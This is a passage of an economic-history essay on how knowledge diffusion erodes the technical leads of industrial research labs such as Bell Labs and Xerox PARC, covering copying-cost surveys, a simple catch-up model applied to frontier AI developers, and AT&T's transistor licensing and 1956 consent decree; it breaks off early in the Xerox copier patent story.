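# How the spread of technology wears down leading industrial labs, from Bell Labs to frontier AI developers

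## What the leading labs were, and three ways to lose a lead

An industrial research laboratory is a part of a company that does long-range research as well as product development. Its staff may spend years on a question in physics or chemistry without knowing whether it will lead to a product, and the company pays for the work from its other earnings. In the United States, such laboratories spread after 1900 and flourished in the decades after the Second World War, when Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC laid much of the groundwork for modern electronics and computing. Other firms built industries on that work, and the companies that owned the three labs lost their lead.

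Their history is attracting new interest because a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now spend very large sums on AI models that rivals are working hard to match. Whether research can keep a company ahead depends a good deal on how knowledge leaves the company.

### Why companies began to do their own research

German dye makers supplied the model for industrial labs. The synthetic dye industry began in Britain, where William Perkin made mauve from coal tar in 1856. But German firms such as BASF and Bayer had about half of the world industry by 1870 and about 85 per cent by 1900, according to *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008), from the trade publisher ICIS. Britain and the United States had more raw materials and more home demand, so neither explains Germany's lead.

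Research laboratories can explain only part of the German dye companies' lead. Homburg (1992), in *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900*, found that several of the larger companies set up research organisations between 1877 and 1883, by which time they already had half the market. University-trained chemists had worked in industry since the start of the nineteenth century, but as managers, works chemists and analysts, and only rarely in research. Around 1880, companies began to give research its own staff and chain of command.

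American companies of the period mostly bought their inventions. Railways and telegraph companies kept laboratories to test materials and judge what outside inventors offered them. In 1885 T. D. Lockwood, head of the patent department at American Bell Telephone, wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". The telephone company turned to in-house research in 1907, according to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019), which also quotes Lockwood.

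General Electric (GE) turned to research earlier, alarmed by a threat to its lighting business. In the 1890s its hold on electric lighting rested on the carbon-filament bulb, which Thomas Edison had invented in 1879. Then the German chemist Walther Nernst devised a lamp that needed no vacuum and was 50 per cent more efficient, and GE's rival Westinghouse bought the patent rights. GE's managers approved a proposal from their engineer Charles Steinmetz for a research laboratory. It opened in Schenectady, New York, on 15 December 1900, according to EBSCO's *General Electric Opens Research Laboratory*. It had no direct connection with Edison's invention workshop, which, as Homburg points out, Edison controlled himself and GE never owned. The laboratory soon justified its cost. William Coolidge made bulbs last longer by finding a way to replace carbon with tungsten, and in 1913 Irving Langmuir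 filled the bulb with an inert gas to stop it blackening, a design that became the industry standard.

Arora and colleagues use the case of DuPont, the American explosives and chemicals company, to argue that a company could not simply go on buying patents. In their account, DuPont failed repeatedly in the 1910s to use British patents for viscose rayon, an artificial silk made from cellulose, because it lacked the science to understand them, and it eventually needed a joint venture with the British firm Courtauld.

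The details of that account are doubtful. Courtaulds had bought the American viscose rights for itself, and its subsidiary, American Viscose, began production in 1911, according to the company history *Courtaulds plc*. Mueller (1962), in *The Origins of the Basic Inventions*, used the records of antitrust cases and gives a different account. DuPont tried and failed to develop another process, based on nitrocellulose. It then tried to buy American Viscose but thought the price excessive. In 1919 it turned to a French company, the Comptoir des Textiles Artificiels, which put its viscose technology into a joint company and held 40 per cent of the shares. DuPont sent a manager, Leonard Yerkes, to inspect the French plant before it signed, and production began at Buffalo, New York, in the spring of 1921, according to Hagley Library's *DuPont Rayon Co., 1920-1952*. According to the Société Chimique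 de France, the French chemical society, skilled organic chemists were scarce in America, so DuPont's managers decided that the quickest way forward was to buy processes that already worked in a factory.

The corrected story still supports the larger point, and arguably strengthens it. DuPont had money and had run research laboratories since the early 1900s, but it still could not work out a commercial rayon process alone. It needed the French to share practical know-how from a running plant, as well as the legal right to copy it. Economists call such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but have not written down, and that passes mainly through contact and practice.

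Once DuPont had a working process, its own research paid very well. It acquired cellophane through the same French connection, but the film was not moistureproof. In October 1924 DuPont approved one researcher and between $5,000 and $10,000 to fix this, and by 1927 it was selling a moistureproof version. Mueller reports that this version made up 80 per cent of DuPont's cellophane sales by 1948.

Other companies drew similar conclusions. American chemical firms employed 1,102 scientists in their laboratories in 1921 and 14,066 by the end of the Second World War. Arora and colleagues argue that stricter antitrust enforcement also encouraged this growth, because managers came to see buying other firms as a costlier way to expand than inventing new products.

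### Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC

The great laboratories belonged to companies that dominated their markets, and the National Academies' *Industrial Laboratories and Research in Condensed-Matter and Materials Physics* credits that dominance with making them possible. Market dominance produced large amounts of cash, which the companies could spend on work with no early return.

AT&T, the American telephone company, founded Bell Labs in 1925. AT&T ran the national network as a government-regulated monopoly, and the telephone business paid for the research. At its peak in the late 1960s, the laboratory employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. In late 1947, a Bell Labs team under William Shockley invented the transistor, a small solid device that switches or amplifies an electric current. Nearly all later electronics depends on it. In 1956, a court-approved antitrust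 settlement, known as a consent decree, required AT&T to open its existing patents to other firms. Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs and Charles Townes of Columbia University worked out the main theory behind the laser and published it in 1958.

In 1945 IBM, the computer maker, set up the laboratory that became the core of IBM Research. The company's money came from mainframes, the large central computers that companies and governments used for records and calculations, and its researchers and engineers made most of the advances in mainframes between 1950 and 1980. IBM and GE both developed the semiconductor laser, a light source small enough for communications equipment. At IBM's Zurich laboratory, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show single atoms on a surface, and received a share of the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for it.

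Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970 and funded it with profits from its office copiers. Over the next decade, PARC's researchers created the laser printer, the Ethernet system for connecting computers in a building, and the first personal computer with a graphical user interface, which let users work with pictures on a screen instead of typing commands. A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, with money from the US defence research agency ARPA, had already developed the mouse and an early form of the graphical interface in the 1960s. PARC hired many of that group's members, so Xerox gained from researchers changing employers before any rival gained from Xerox's research.

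### Technical lead, market and laboratory

A company with a laboratory like these can lose three different things, and it is easy to run them together under the word "decline".

- **The technical lead** is the time by which one organisation can do something before its rivals can. A company loses it when a rival has a working equivalent.
- **The market** goes when customers buy from rivals, whoever made the invention.
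- **The laboratory** goes when its owner shrinks it, sells it or closes it.

DuPont's business in tetraethyl lead, an additive for petrol, shows that a company can lose its technical lead but keep its market and its laboratories. DuPont began selling the additive in February 1923, using a process that a General Motors researcher had discovered. Standard Oil of New Jersey then found a better process. In June 1924 DuPont's president, Irénée du Pont, wrote to Alfred Sloan of General Motors that a plant for the new method would be cheaper to build and run. DuPont's technical lead had lasted about sixteen months. It kept its market because Standard agreed by contract to let it use the new process, and from 1926 to 1948 DuPont made all the tetraethyl lead in the country. Mueller thinks DuPont would have been in a weaker position if Standard had chosen to make and sell the additive itself.

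The losses can also come in another order. A company may keep selling its old products for years after giving up the research behind them, as DuPont did when it closed its central laboratory in 2016. Market dominance paid for the large laboratories, so a company that loses its market may be unable to afford the research some years later, even if the research is as good as ever.

### Arrow's problem

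Three terms help explain how a lead wears away. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, from its originator to others by any route. A *spillover* is a benefit that one firm gets from another's research without paying its full cost. The rayon agreement was diffusion but not much of a spillover, because the French company took 40 per cent of the new business in return. *Appropriability* is how much of the profit from an innovation the innovator can keep.

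In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why appropriability tends to be low. He treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Suppose a company finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Passing on that fact costs almost nothing, so if the company sells it to one buyer, the buyer can pass it on too, ending the company's monopoly. If the company keeps the fact secret, it may not be able to exploit it as well as others could, and any productive use will reveal at least part of it. Employees who change jobs also spread it.

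Information is also hard to sell because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay for it.

Patents only partly solve this problem. The law could charge a fee to everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But a second inventor who hears of the discovery and tests related metals has also used the discovery, as has everyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. A law that charged each of them the right share would be impossibly complicated. Arrow concluded that private companies will do less research than would be best for society, and that the shortfall will be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research.

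He thought that knowledge, once it exists, should spread freely because one more user costs almost nothing, so he was not taking the inventor's side. The same leak can therefore hurt the laboratory and benefit everyone else, which matters when judging the history of Bell Labs or PARC.

Arrow's paper also helps explain why large research programmes sat inside dominant companies. Research is risky, and nobody can sensibly insure it, because a researcher who is guaranteed payment for failure has less reason to succeed. A big corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, can insure itself. Arrow also allowed that a monopolist might keep more of the benefit of its inventions than a firm with many competitors.

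Against this he set a calculation showing that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does. Let P be the monopolist's current profit, and P′ its profit after an invention that cuts costs sharply. The monopolist gains only P′ − P by inventing. An outside inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry has no old profit to replace and can collect all of P′ in royalties. If P is 60 and P′ is 100 (made-up figures), the invention is worth 40 to the monopolist and 100 to the outsider. The gap shrinks when the cost savings are smaller, but the outsider still has more to gain. The calculation assumes that the outsider can collect every royalty due, so it leaves out the leaks that the rest of the paper is about. It shows why a dominant company might hold back from inventing, but not how strong that reason is in practice.

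The weakest part of Arrow's argument is probably its premise that a buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost. That is true of a fact about a metal, but not of a rayon plant in 1919, when DuPont preferred to share ownership of a new business with people who already knew how to run one. The strength of Arrow's conclusion in any industry depends on the cost of copying, which he did not measure.

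### What an AI developer has to protect

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access, either by subscription or by charging other companies for each request their software makes. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

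Much of Arrow's problem also applies to AI developers. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while copying its weights costs almost nothing. Every paying customer sees the model's answers, which reveal something about it, and the researchers who know how to train it can take jobs elsewhere. But a rival needs expensive computing power even to run a large model, and some of the skill of training is presumably tacit, as it was in rayon. Investors want to know whether these obstacles outweigh the ease of copying, because a lead has to last long enough to repay what the model cost. Governments want to know too, because rules that bind a few leading developers will do less good if many others can soon build the same thing.

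## How fast and how cheaply rivals copy

Arrow's argument depends on the cost of copying, which economists had hardly tried to measure until around 1980. Edwin Mansfield of the University of Pennsylvania then began asking companies how soon rivals learned of their new products and what it took to match them. Two later surveys of research managers covered a much wider range of industries. All of this work concerns American manufacturing, and many of the figures are managers' estimates, but they show that copying is cheap for some products and as expensive as inventing for others.

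### When rivals find out

Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals may hear of it when the work is half done.

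Knowing what a competitor is doing is a long way from being able to do it, as DuPont found with rayon.

A technology can leak within a year and still take a decade to change an industry, because companies can be slow to take up new methods that are already in commercial use. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a sample of important new techniques in coal, steel, railways and brewing, such as the continuous mining machine. It generally took more than ten years after a technique's first commercial use for all the major American firms in the industry to begin using it.

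### What a copy costs

In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. They chose both the firms and the products more or less at random. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much time and money a copy would take, though a firm may well overestimate how hard its own work is to copy.

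The researchers counted every cost of bringing a legal copy to market: research, a pilot plant or prototype, factory equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and any work to get round a patent. On average, a copy cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long.

These averages are a poor guide to any single product. For about half of the products, the copy cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the original cost. For about half, the copy took either less than 40 per cent as long as the original or longer than the original.

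About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. The copies were no better than the originals, so extra quality does not explain the cost. According to Mansfield, the innovator in many of these cases knew more about the field than its rivals because it had long made related products. Much of this know-how was presumably tacit. Patents do not disclose it, and rivals could not easily get it elsewhere, at least for a while.

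Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that a few features of a product explain much of the variation in copying costs. They include the share of the innovator's spending that went on research, whether the product was a drug subject to Food and Drug Administration rules, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. Presumably a copier can skip much of the innovator's research but still has to carry out the tests a regulator requires.

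The study measured copying time from the start of the copier's own research. The imitation lag, which is the time between an innovation and a rival's working equivalent, also depends on when the rival starts. Suppose a company spends four years on a product and decides at the end of the first year to develop it fully. A rival hears of the decision 15 months later, starts at once and needs 70 per cent as long, or about 34 months. It reaches the market about a year after the innovator. A second rival also needs 34 months but starts a year after the launch, when it understands the finished product. It arrives almost four years after the innovator.

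The example combines averages from separate studies, and the first rival would have less to copy because it starts before the product exists. But it suggests that a competitor can gain more from hearing about a project early than from the product being easy to copy.

Patents slowed copying less than one might expect. Rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. Firms' median estimate of how much a patent added to the cost of copying was 11 per cent. The figure was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, 10 per cent for chemicals, and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker, because the company would have had to publish information it was keeping secret.

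A small number of patents made copying much slower or more expensive. Mansfield's 1984 paper estimates that patents raised the cost of copying by less than 20 per cent for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six. Firms thought that patents had delayed the first copy by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

Companies still have reason to invent even when copying is this common. Mansfield found that the innovators mostly expected to make money even if copies appeared within a few years. Some also had other protection, such as a well-known brand.

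He and his colleagues estimated the returns on another set of 17 industrial innovations, most of them routine improvements. The median return was 25 per cent a year to the company and 56 per cent to society as a whole. Two later studies, each of 20 innovations, also found that society gained far more than the innovator. Much of the difference went to customers through lower prices, rather than to rivals as profit. Arrow's problem was real for the companies in the sample, since most of the benefit went to others, but they typically still earned a good return.

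### How managers ranked patents, secrecy and speed

Mansfield's detailed figures cover only four industries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, extended the questions to most of American manufacturing in what later researchers call the Yale survey. They contacted publicly traded firms that spent heavily on research, and 650 research managers in 130 lines of business replied, a response rate of 41.6 per cent. The managers described what was typical of their industry, so they did not have to reveal their own firm's practices. They rated each way of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

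| Way of protecting an innovation | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |

A firm moves down the learning curve when its costs fall as it gains experience making something. For new products, managers rated this experience, lead time, and good sales and service well above patents. Sales and service are complementary assets, meaning things besides the invention that a firm needs to profit from it.

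Secrecy scored better for processes than for products because a firm can hide a process inside its factory but has to advertise a product and sell it to customers.

The drug industry was the clear exception, the only one of the 18 industries with at least ten replies in which most managers thought product patents more effective than any other protection. Drug managers gave product patents an average score of 6.5. Organic chemicals came next at 6.1, while computers scored only 3.4. Levin and colleagues think the likely reason is that a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has a much harder time judging whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. Across the whole survey, managers said the most important weakness of patents was that rivals could legally invent around them.

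The managers also estimated how much a competitor would have to spend, as a share of the innovator's research and development cost, to copy a product well enough to significantly affect the market. The table shows the most common answer among the industries, using each industry's median reply.

| Type of new product | Cost of copying | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76 to 100 per cent | 1 to 3 years |
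| Major, unpatented | 51 to 75 per cent | 1 to 3 years |
| Typical, patented | 51 to 75 per cent | 1 to 3 years |
| Typical, unpatented | 26 to 50 per cent | 6 months to 1 year |

These answers roughly agree with Mansfield's, though he also counted factories and marketing. In nine of the ten industries he covered in 1985, the median firm thought rivals knew how a new product worked within six to twelve months. Copying a major product took longer in most industries, as expected if it is harder to work out how to make a product than to find out what it is.

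Respondents in 30 of the 127 industries thought that copying a major patented innovation would cost more than the original research, and those in another 12 thought that nobody could copy one in time to matter. A few industries, including guided missiles and some kinds of industrial machinery, had weak patents but very high copying costs, probably because their products were too complicated to take apart and understand cheaply.

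The number of firms able to copy an innovation was also small. The most common answer was three to five for a major innovation and six to ten for a typical one. A technology can therefore leak to a whole industry while only a handful of companies gain the means to compete.

For products, managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, with a score of 5.0. Studying the rival's product scored 4.8, buying a licence 4.6, and hiring the rival's researchers 4.1. This result does not fit well with Arrow's picture of a buyer who simply receives the information. Mansfield drew a similar lesson from evidence that firms with large research budgets are quick to adopt technology developed elsewhere. Doing their own research also helps these firms understand other people's research.

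The Yale survey has serious weaknesses. It left out start-ups without publicly traded shares, and patents may matter more to a small firm with no sales force or factory to rely on. Richard Gilbert, commenting on the paper at the time, pointed out that the survey also missed competitors that had already failed. Leaving them out may make innovation look safer than it was.

Another commentator, Zvi Griliches, doubted that a 5 from one manager meant the same as a 5 from another, and noted that replies varied widely within a single industry. He also questioned the usefulness of the high scores for lead time. A long lead is obviously useful, but "how is that to be accomplished?" he asked. A company can choose to apply for a patent, but it can't simply choose to have a lead.

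The result is still informative, though his objection limits what a company can do with it. In the survey, managers' ratings of lead time had almost no connection with how long they thought copying took. Apparently a firm can profit from being first, and can sometimes keep its hold on the market, even when rivals catch up quickly, perhaps because it has already won customers and cut its costs.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh addressed some of these weaknesses in a 1994 survey run from Carnegie Mellon University and reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They sampled industrial research labs of all sizes and received 1,478 replies. They also replaced the seven-point scale with a question that was easier to interpret, asking each lab manager what percentage of the firm's recent innovations each kind of protection had worked for.

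For new products, secrecy and lead time each protected just over half of innovations on average. Patents came last among the main kinds of protection. In computers and communications equipment, managers put most weight on lead time. The new scale counts all innovations equally, which is a drawback because a firm might patent only one product in ten and still make most of its profit from that one.

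The biggest change since the Yale survey was the rise of secrecy. To make the two surveys comparable, Cohen and colleagues removed the smaller firms from their sample and matched 33 industries. Secrecy was not among the top two ways of protecting new products in any of these industries in the Yale survey, but by 1994 it was among the top two in 24. The number of industries with patents in the top two also rose, from seven to twelve.

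The researchers did not know why secrecy had become so important. They checked whether their new questions had produced the result, and found that secrecy also ranked just behind lead time and well ahead of patents in a separate 1995 pilot survey that used a scale like Yale's. Managers had also become more worried about how much a patent application discloses. If firms were keeping more secret, the leak rates Mansfield measured may have been too high for the 1990s.

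### A simple model of catching up

The studies treat each product as a single event in which one firm invents something and another copies it. But laboratories such as Bell Labs produced a stream of inventions, and AI developers keep improving their models, so the leader has usually developed something newer by the time a follower has copied its last product. A short calculation shows what happens to the gap between them.

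Suppose one score measures how good each company's technology is. The leader gains *v* points a year, and the follower gains *u* points a year from its own research. The follower also learns from the leader, and it learns faster when it is further behind. If the gap between their scores is *G* and diffusion closes a fraction *d* of it each year, the follower gains a total of *u* + *d* × *G* points a year.

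The gap grows by whatever the leader gains and shrinks by whatever the follower gains:

dG/dt = v − u − d × G

Here dG/dt is the rate at which the gap changes. When the gap is small, the follower has little to learn and the leader pulls away. When the gap is large, the follower learns quickly and closes in. In between, the two effects cancel out and the gap stays the same. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the size at which it settles:

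G = (v − u) / d

To turn this gap into time, divide it by the leader's speed. The result is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now:

lag = (1 − u/v) / d

Suppose a leader gains 10 points a year, a follower gains 6 from its own research, and diffusion closes the gap between them at a rate of 0.8 a year. The gap settles at 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points, or half a year of the leader's progress. The follower then gains another 4 points a year through diffusion, so it improves as fast as the leader and stays six months behind.

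The lead eventually settles at 5 points, whatever its starting size. A 20-point lead falls to about 12 points after a year and 8 after two. If the leader and its rival start level, the leader pulls ahead until the gap reaches 5 points.

Changing one number at a time shows what moves the lag.

| Case | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (v = 10, u = 6, d = 0.8) | 5 points | 6 months |
| Leaks half as fast (d = 0.4) | 10 points | 12 months |
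| Leaks twice as fast (d = 1.6) | 2.5 points | 3 months |
| Faster leader (v = 15) | 11.25 points | 9 months |
| Stronger follower (u = 8) | 2.5 points | 3 months |

Leakage therefore limits a lead but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the leader keeps moving faster than the follower could on its own. Without leakage, the leader in the starting case would pull away by another 4 points every year. Leakage keeps the lag from settling above 1/*d* years (15 months here), however fast the leader moves. In this example, the leader gains more time by halving the leaks than by moving 50% faster.

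If the follower's own research is faster than the leader's, the follower catches up and goes ahead. It also overtakes a leader that stops, but catching up takes longer than the original lag. In the starting case, a follower six months behind needs nearly eight months to draw level. It gains 10 points a year at first, but the gain from diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, leaving only the 6 points a year from its own research.

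*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same structure to study two countries competing in AI. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Its own research also speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models. These assumptions imply that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and calculated the diffusion rate from them, so none of these figures is a measurement. The paper is much more useful for its reasoning about what happens when a leader pauses than as evidence of how fast AI knowledge spreads.

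Mansfield and the later surveys didn't measure *d* either. The Yale managers' estimate that copying a major innovation takes one to three years allows a very rough guess. If a follower did no research of its own and always stayed that far behind, *d* would be between about 0.3 and 1. But such a follower is hard to imagine, because the managers thought independent research was the best way to learn from a rival. *d* probably depends on *u*, so a company that cut its own research would also get worse at copying.

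The model also assumes that progress is smooth. In practice, a follower may stumble on a better method and overtake the leader in a month, or a leader may make a discovery that nobody else can reproduce for years. Mansfield's figure of one product in seven suggests that such obstacles to copying are fairly common.

A change of technology causes a different problem, because it can make a company's lead irrelevant even if no rival has caught up. A company may be far ahead in vacuum tubes when customers switch to transistors and will no longer pay for better tubes.

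The equation also treats the leader's speed as fixed, but that speed depends on how much research the leader can fund from its earnings or from investors. If copies push down prices, the leader may no longer be able to afford the pace that kept it ahead. A six-month lead might bring in enough profit to pay for the next round of research in one industry and hardly any profit in another.

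## Publication, licensing and antitrust orders: the transistor and the copier

The rivals in Mansfield's studies mostly had to work out a new product for themselves. Sometimes an inventor teaches its rivals instead, because it expects to gain or because a government requires it. AT&T taught other companies to make transistors in 1952, and in 1956 it agreed in an antitrust settlement to license its existing patents for free. In 1975 Xerox agreed to open its copier patents. Patent records give a rough idea of how much each decision mattered and what the inventor lost by it.

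### How Bell Labs taught other companies to make transistors

Bell Labs had a working transistor in late 1947 and announced it in the summer of 1948. Other engineers could learn what the device was from the two main patents, which came out in 1950 and 1951, but making a transistor was much harder. A manufacturer had to grow large single crystals of germanium or silicon, prepare their surfaces and attach metal leads, and Bell Labs was still developing the methods.

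In September 1951 Bell Labs held a meeting on the transistor for military users, and about 300 scientists and engineers came. According to the American broadcaster PBS, they left with a good sense of what a transistor could do but little idea of how to build one. An engineer from Hughes Aircraft who attended recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell Labs shared its manufacturing secrets only with companies that took out a patent licence.

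A licence cost $25,000, or about $245,000 in 2021 money, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). The payment was an advance on royalties, which AT&T first set at 5 per cent of the price of each transistor and cut to 2 per cent in 1953. At 5 per cent, the advance covered royalties on the first $500,000 of sales, so a company that sold at least that much paid nothing beyond the royalties themselves. AT&T charged no royalties on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices.

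In April 1952 more than 100 people came to Bell Labs for a nine-day course and toured the factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made transistors. Computer History Museum's *1952* gives the number of companies as 40, which matches the 26 American and 14 foreign licensees listed in Bell Labs' own history. EEJournal found other accounts that give anything from 20 to 40. Those that give 26 presumably count only the American companies. It is unclear whether every company had paid before it came.

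Bell Labs published much of the material in *The Transistor*, a 792-page volume from 1951 that became known as "Ma Bell's Cookbook". A commercial publisher later sold a revised edition. The factory tour and the nine days with Bell's engineers could pass on some of the tacit knowledge that a book leaves out.

Small companies made good use of this. The electronics firm Centralab sent Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip. Texas Instruments also attended, and later produced the first American pocket transistor radio under a researcher it had hired from Bell Labs.

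The young Japanese company that became Sony had its own pocket radio on the market by 1957 and sold more than 1.5 million of them. The company probably did not take part in 1952, although the Computer History Museum lists it as a participant. It applied for its licence only in 1953 and received it in 1954.

### Why AT&T shared

AT&T had a legal reason to license the transistor on generous terms. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate it from Western Electric, accusing AT&T of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. High prices for transistor licences would have seemed to support that accusation. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the head of Bell Labs, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly.

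Kelly also thought that other laboratories would improve the transistor, as did Jack Morton, the engineer who led its development at Bell Labs. AT&T needed huge numbers of switches and amplifiers for its network, so it would benefit from cheaper and more reliable ones no matter who improved them.

AT&T could take this view because it made its money from telephone service. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, and a semiconductor firm could not take that business away however good its transistors were. In the simple model of catching up, AT&T was deliberately raising *d*, the rate at which its knowledge spread, but a shorter lead in transistors did its business little harm.

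It is hard to say which reason mattered more. The evidence for the engineers' reasoning includes internal memos written about ten years later, when the decision already looked wise. The lawsuit may have persuaded senior managers to do what Morton already wanted.

### What the transistor licences changed

Nagler and colleagues tried to measure how much the licences and the teaching sped up later invention. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents. They then matched 72 of the Bell patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had received the same number of citations before 1952.

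Citations of the transistor patents and the comparison patents followed similar paths until the 1952 course, and then citations of the transistor patents jumped. The extra citations amounted to about 135 per cent of what the comparison patents received. Citations did not rise further when the 1956 settlement cut royalties to zero. Companies apparently cared much more about access to the technology than about the 2 per cent royalty.

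The teaching seems to have helped too. The extra citations were about six times the comparison level among companies that had attended a Bell Labs meeting, and roughly equal to it among the others. But the companies that attended were probably the most interested to begin with, so some of the difference would have appeared without the teaching.

Very few companies had attended, too. Those that had not attended produced about two-thirds of the total increase, and companies that had neither attended nor bought one of the first licences produced about 60 per cent. So the patents and the books were enough for many inventors. The transistor therefore seems to have been easier to learn from paper than rayon was, although citing a transistor patent in a new radio design takes less skill than running a transistor factory.

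Almost none of the increase came from former Bell inventors or people who had patented with them. Departures such as Shockley's, which helped start the semiconductor industry in California, therefore don't explain the increase.

The comparison has a clear weakness, because nothing else invented in the period was much like the transistor. The most-cited patent in the comparison group, for example, covers a television device from the electronics company RCA. The researchers therefore ran a second test on the transistor patents alone, comparing citations from inside and outside telecommunications. Only citations from outside rose strongly, which fits the idea that AT&T still blocked competitors in its own business. The study can't show whether the licences led to inventions that would otherwise never have happened or only brought inventions forward by a few years.

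### The 1956 decree

The government's lawsuit ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree much milder than the government had sought. AT&T kept Western Electric, an outcome the Department of Defense had lobbied hard for because it relied on Bell Labs for military research.

AT&T itself had proposed licensing its patents in 1954, as its only major concession. Its shares outperformed the market by about 11 per cent early that year, as the talks progressed. Investors evidently thought the company was getting a good deal.

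The decree's two main terms required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge and later ones at reasonable royalties, and barred it from any business outside telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired patents in the United States. AT&T had previously charged royalties of between 1 and 6 per cent of the sales price.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the same matched-patent method to study the effect. They found comparison patents for 4,533 of the Bell patents published before the lawsuit began. Up to 1954, other companies cited the two groups equally often. In 1955, as news of the settlement was getting out, citations of the Bell patents began to exceed those of the comparison patents, and over the next five years they were 17 per cent higher than they would otherwise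 have been. For all 7,820 patents, that would be roughly 1,000 extra citations.

Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations of Bell patents rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for everyone else. A large company could usually bargain for a licence by offering its own patents in return, but a start-up had little to offer.

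The decree excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse from the free licences because they already exchanged patents with AT&T. These three companies did not cite Bell patents more often afterwards. This is good evidence that free access caused the increase in citations by other companies, since a general surge of interest in Bell's fields should have affected these three too.

The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at only 7 per cent, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers made the comparison. The peer-reviewed version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

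The government had set out to open the telecommunications market. Other companies could now use AT&T's patents to make a better telephone, but they had almost nobody to sell it to, because AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from any other manufacturer. The licences were effective in other industries, where AT&T wasn't selling anything and where about 58 per cent of the freed patents had their main use.

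The evidence for the decree's effect does not extend to the spread of the transistor. Watzinger and colleagues note in a summary of their research that transistor patents do not drive the main result. The main sample stops at 1949, before the two most important transistor patents came out. By the time of the decree in 1956, any company that wanted to make transistors had been able to buy a licence for four years. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, credited the transistor's spread to the lawsuit of 1949 and the generous licensing that followed. If he was right, the threat of antitrust action did more for the semiconductor industry than the eventual order.

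AT&T did very well throughout this period. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965. It filed slightly fewer patents than expected from its earlier share of each field, and it shifted more of its research to telephones, the only business AT&T was still allowed to be in. Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return, so it didn't need to make money from each invention.

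AT&T had given up its technical lead in transistors and its chance to sell them to outside customers, but it kept its own market until the government broke up the company in 1984.

### The copier patents

Xerox had much more to lose, because it sold the product that its patents protected. In 1959 it launched the 914, the first office machine that made copies quickly on ordinary paper at the press of a button. It protected the technology with more than 2,000 patents and refused to license any of them to other makers of plain-paper copiers. When IBM brought out a rival machine in 1970, Xerox sued at once, and it sued Litton Industries in 1972.

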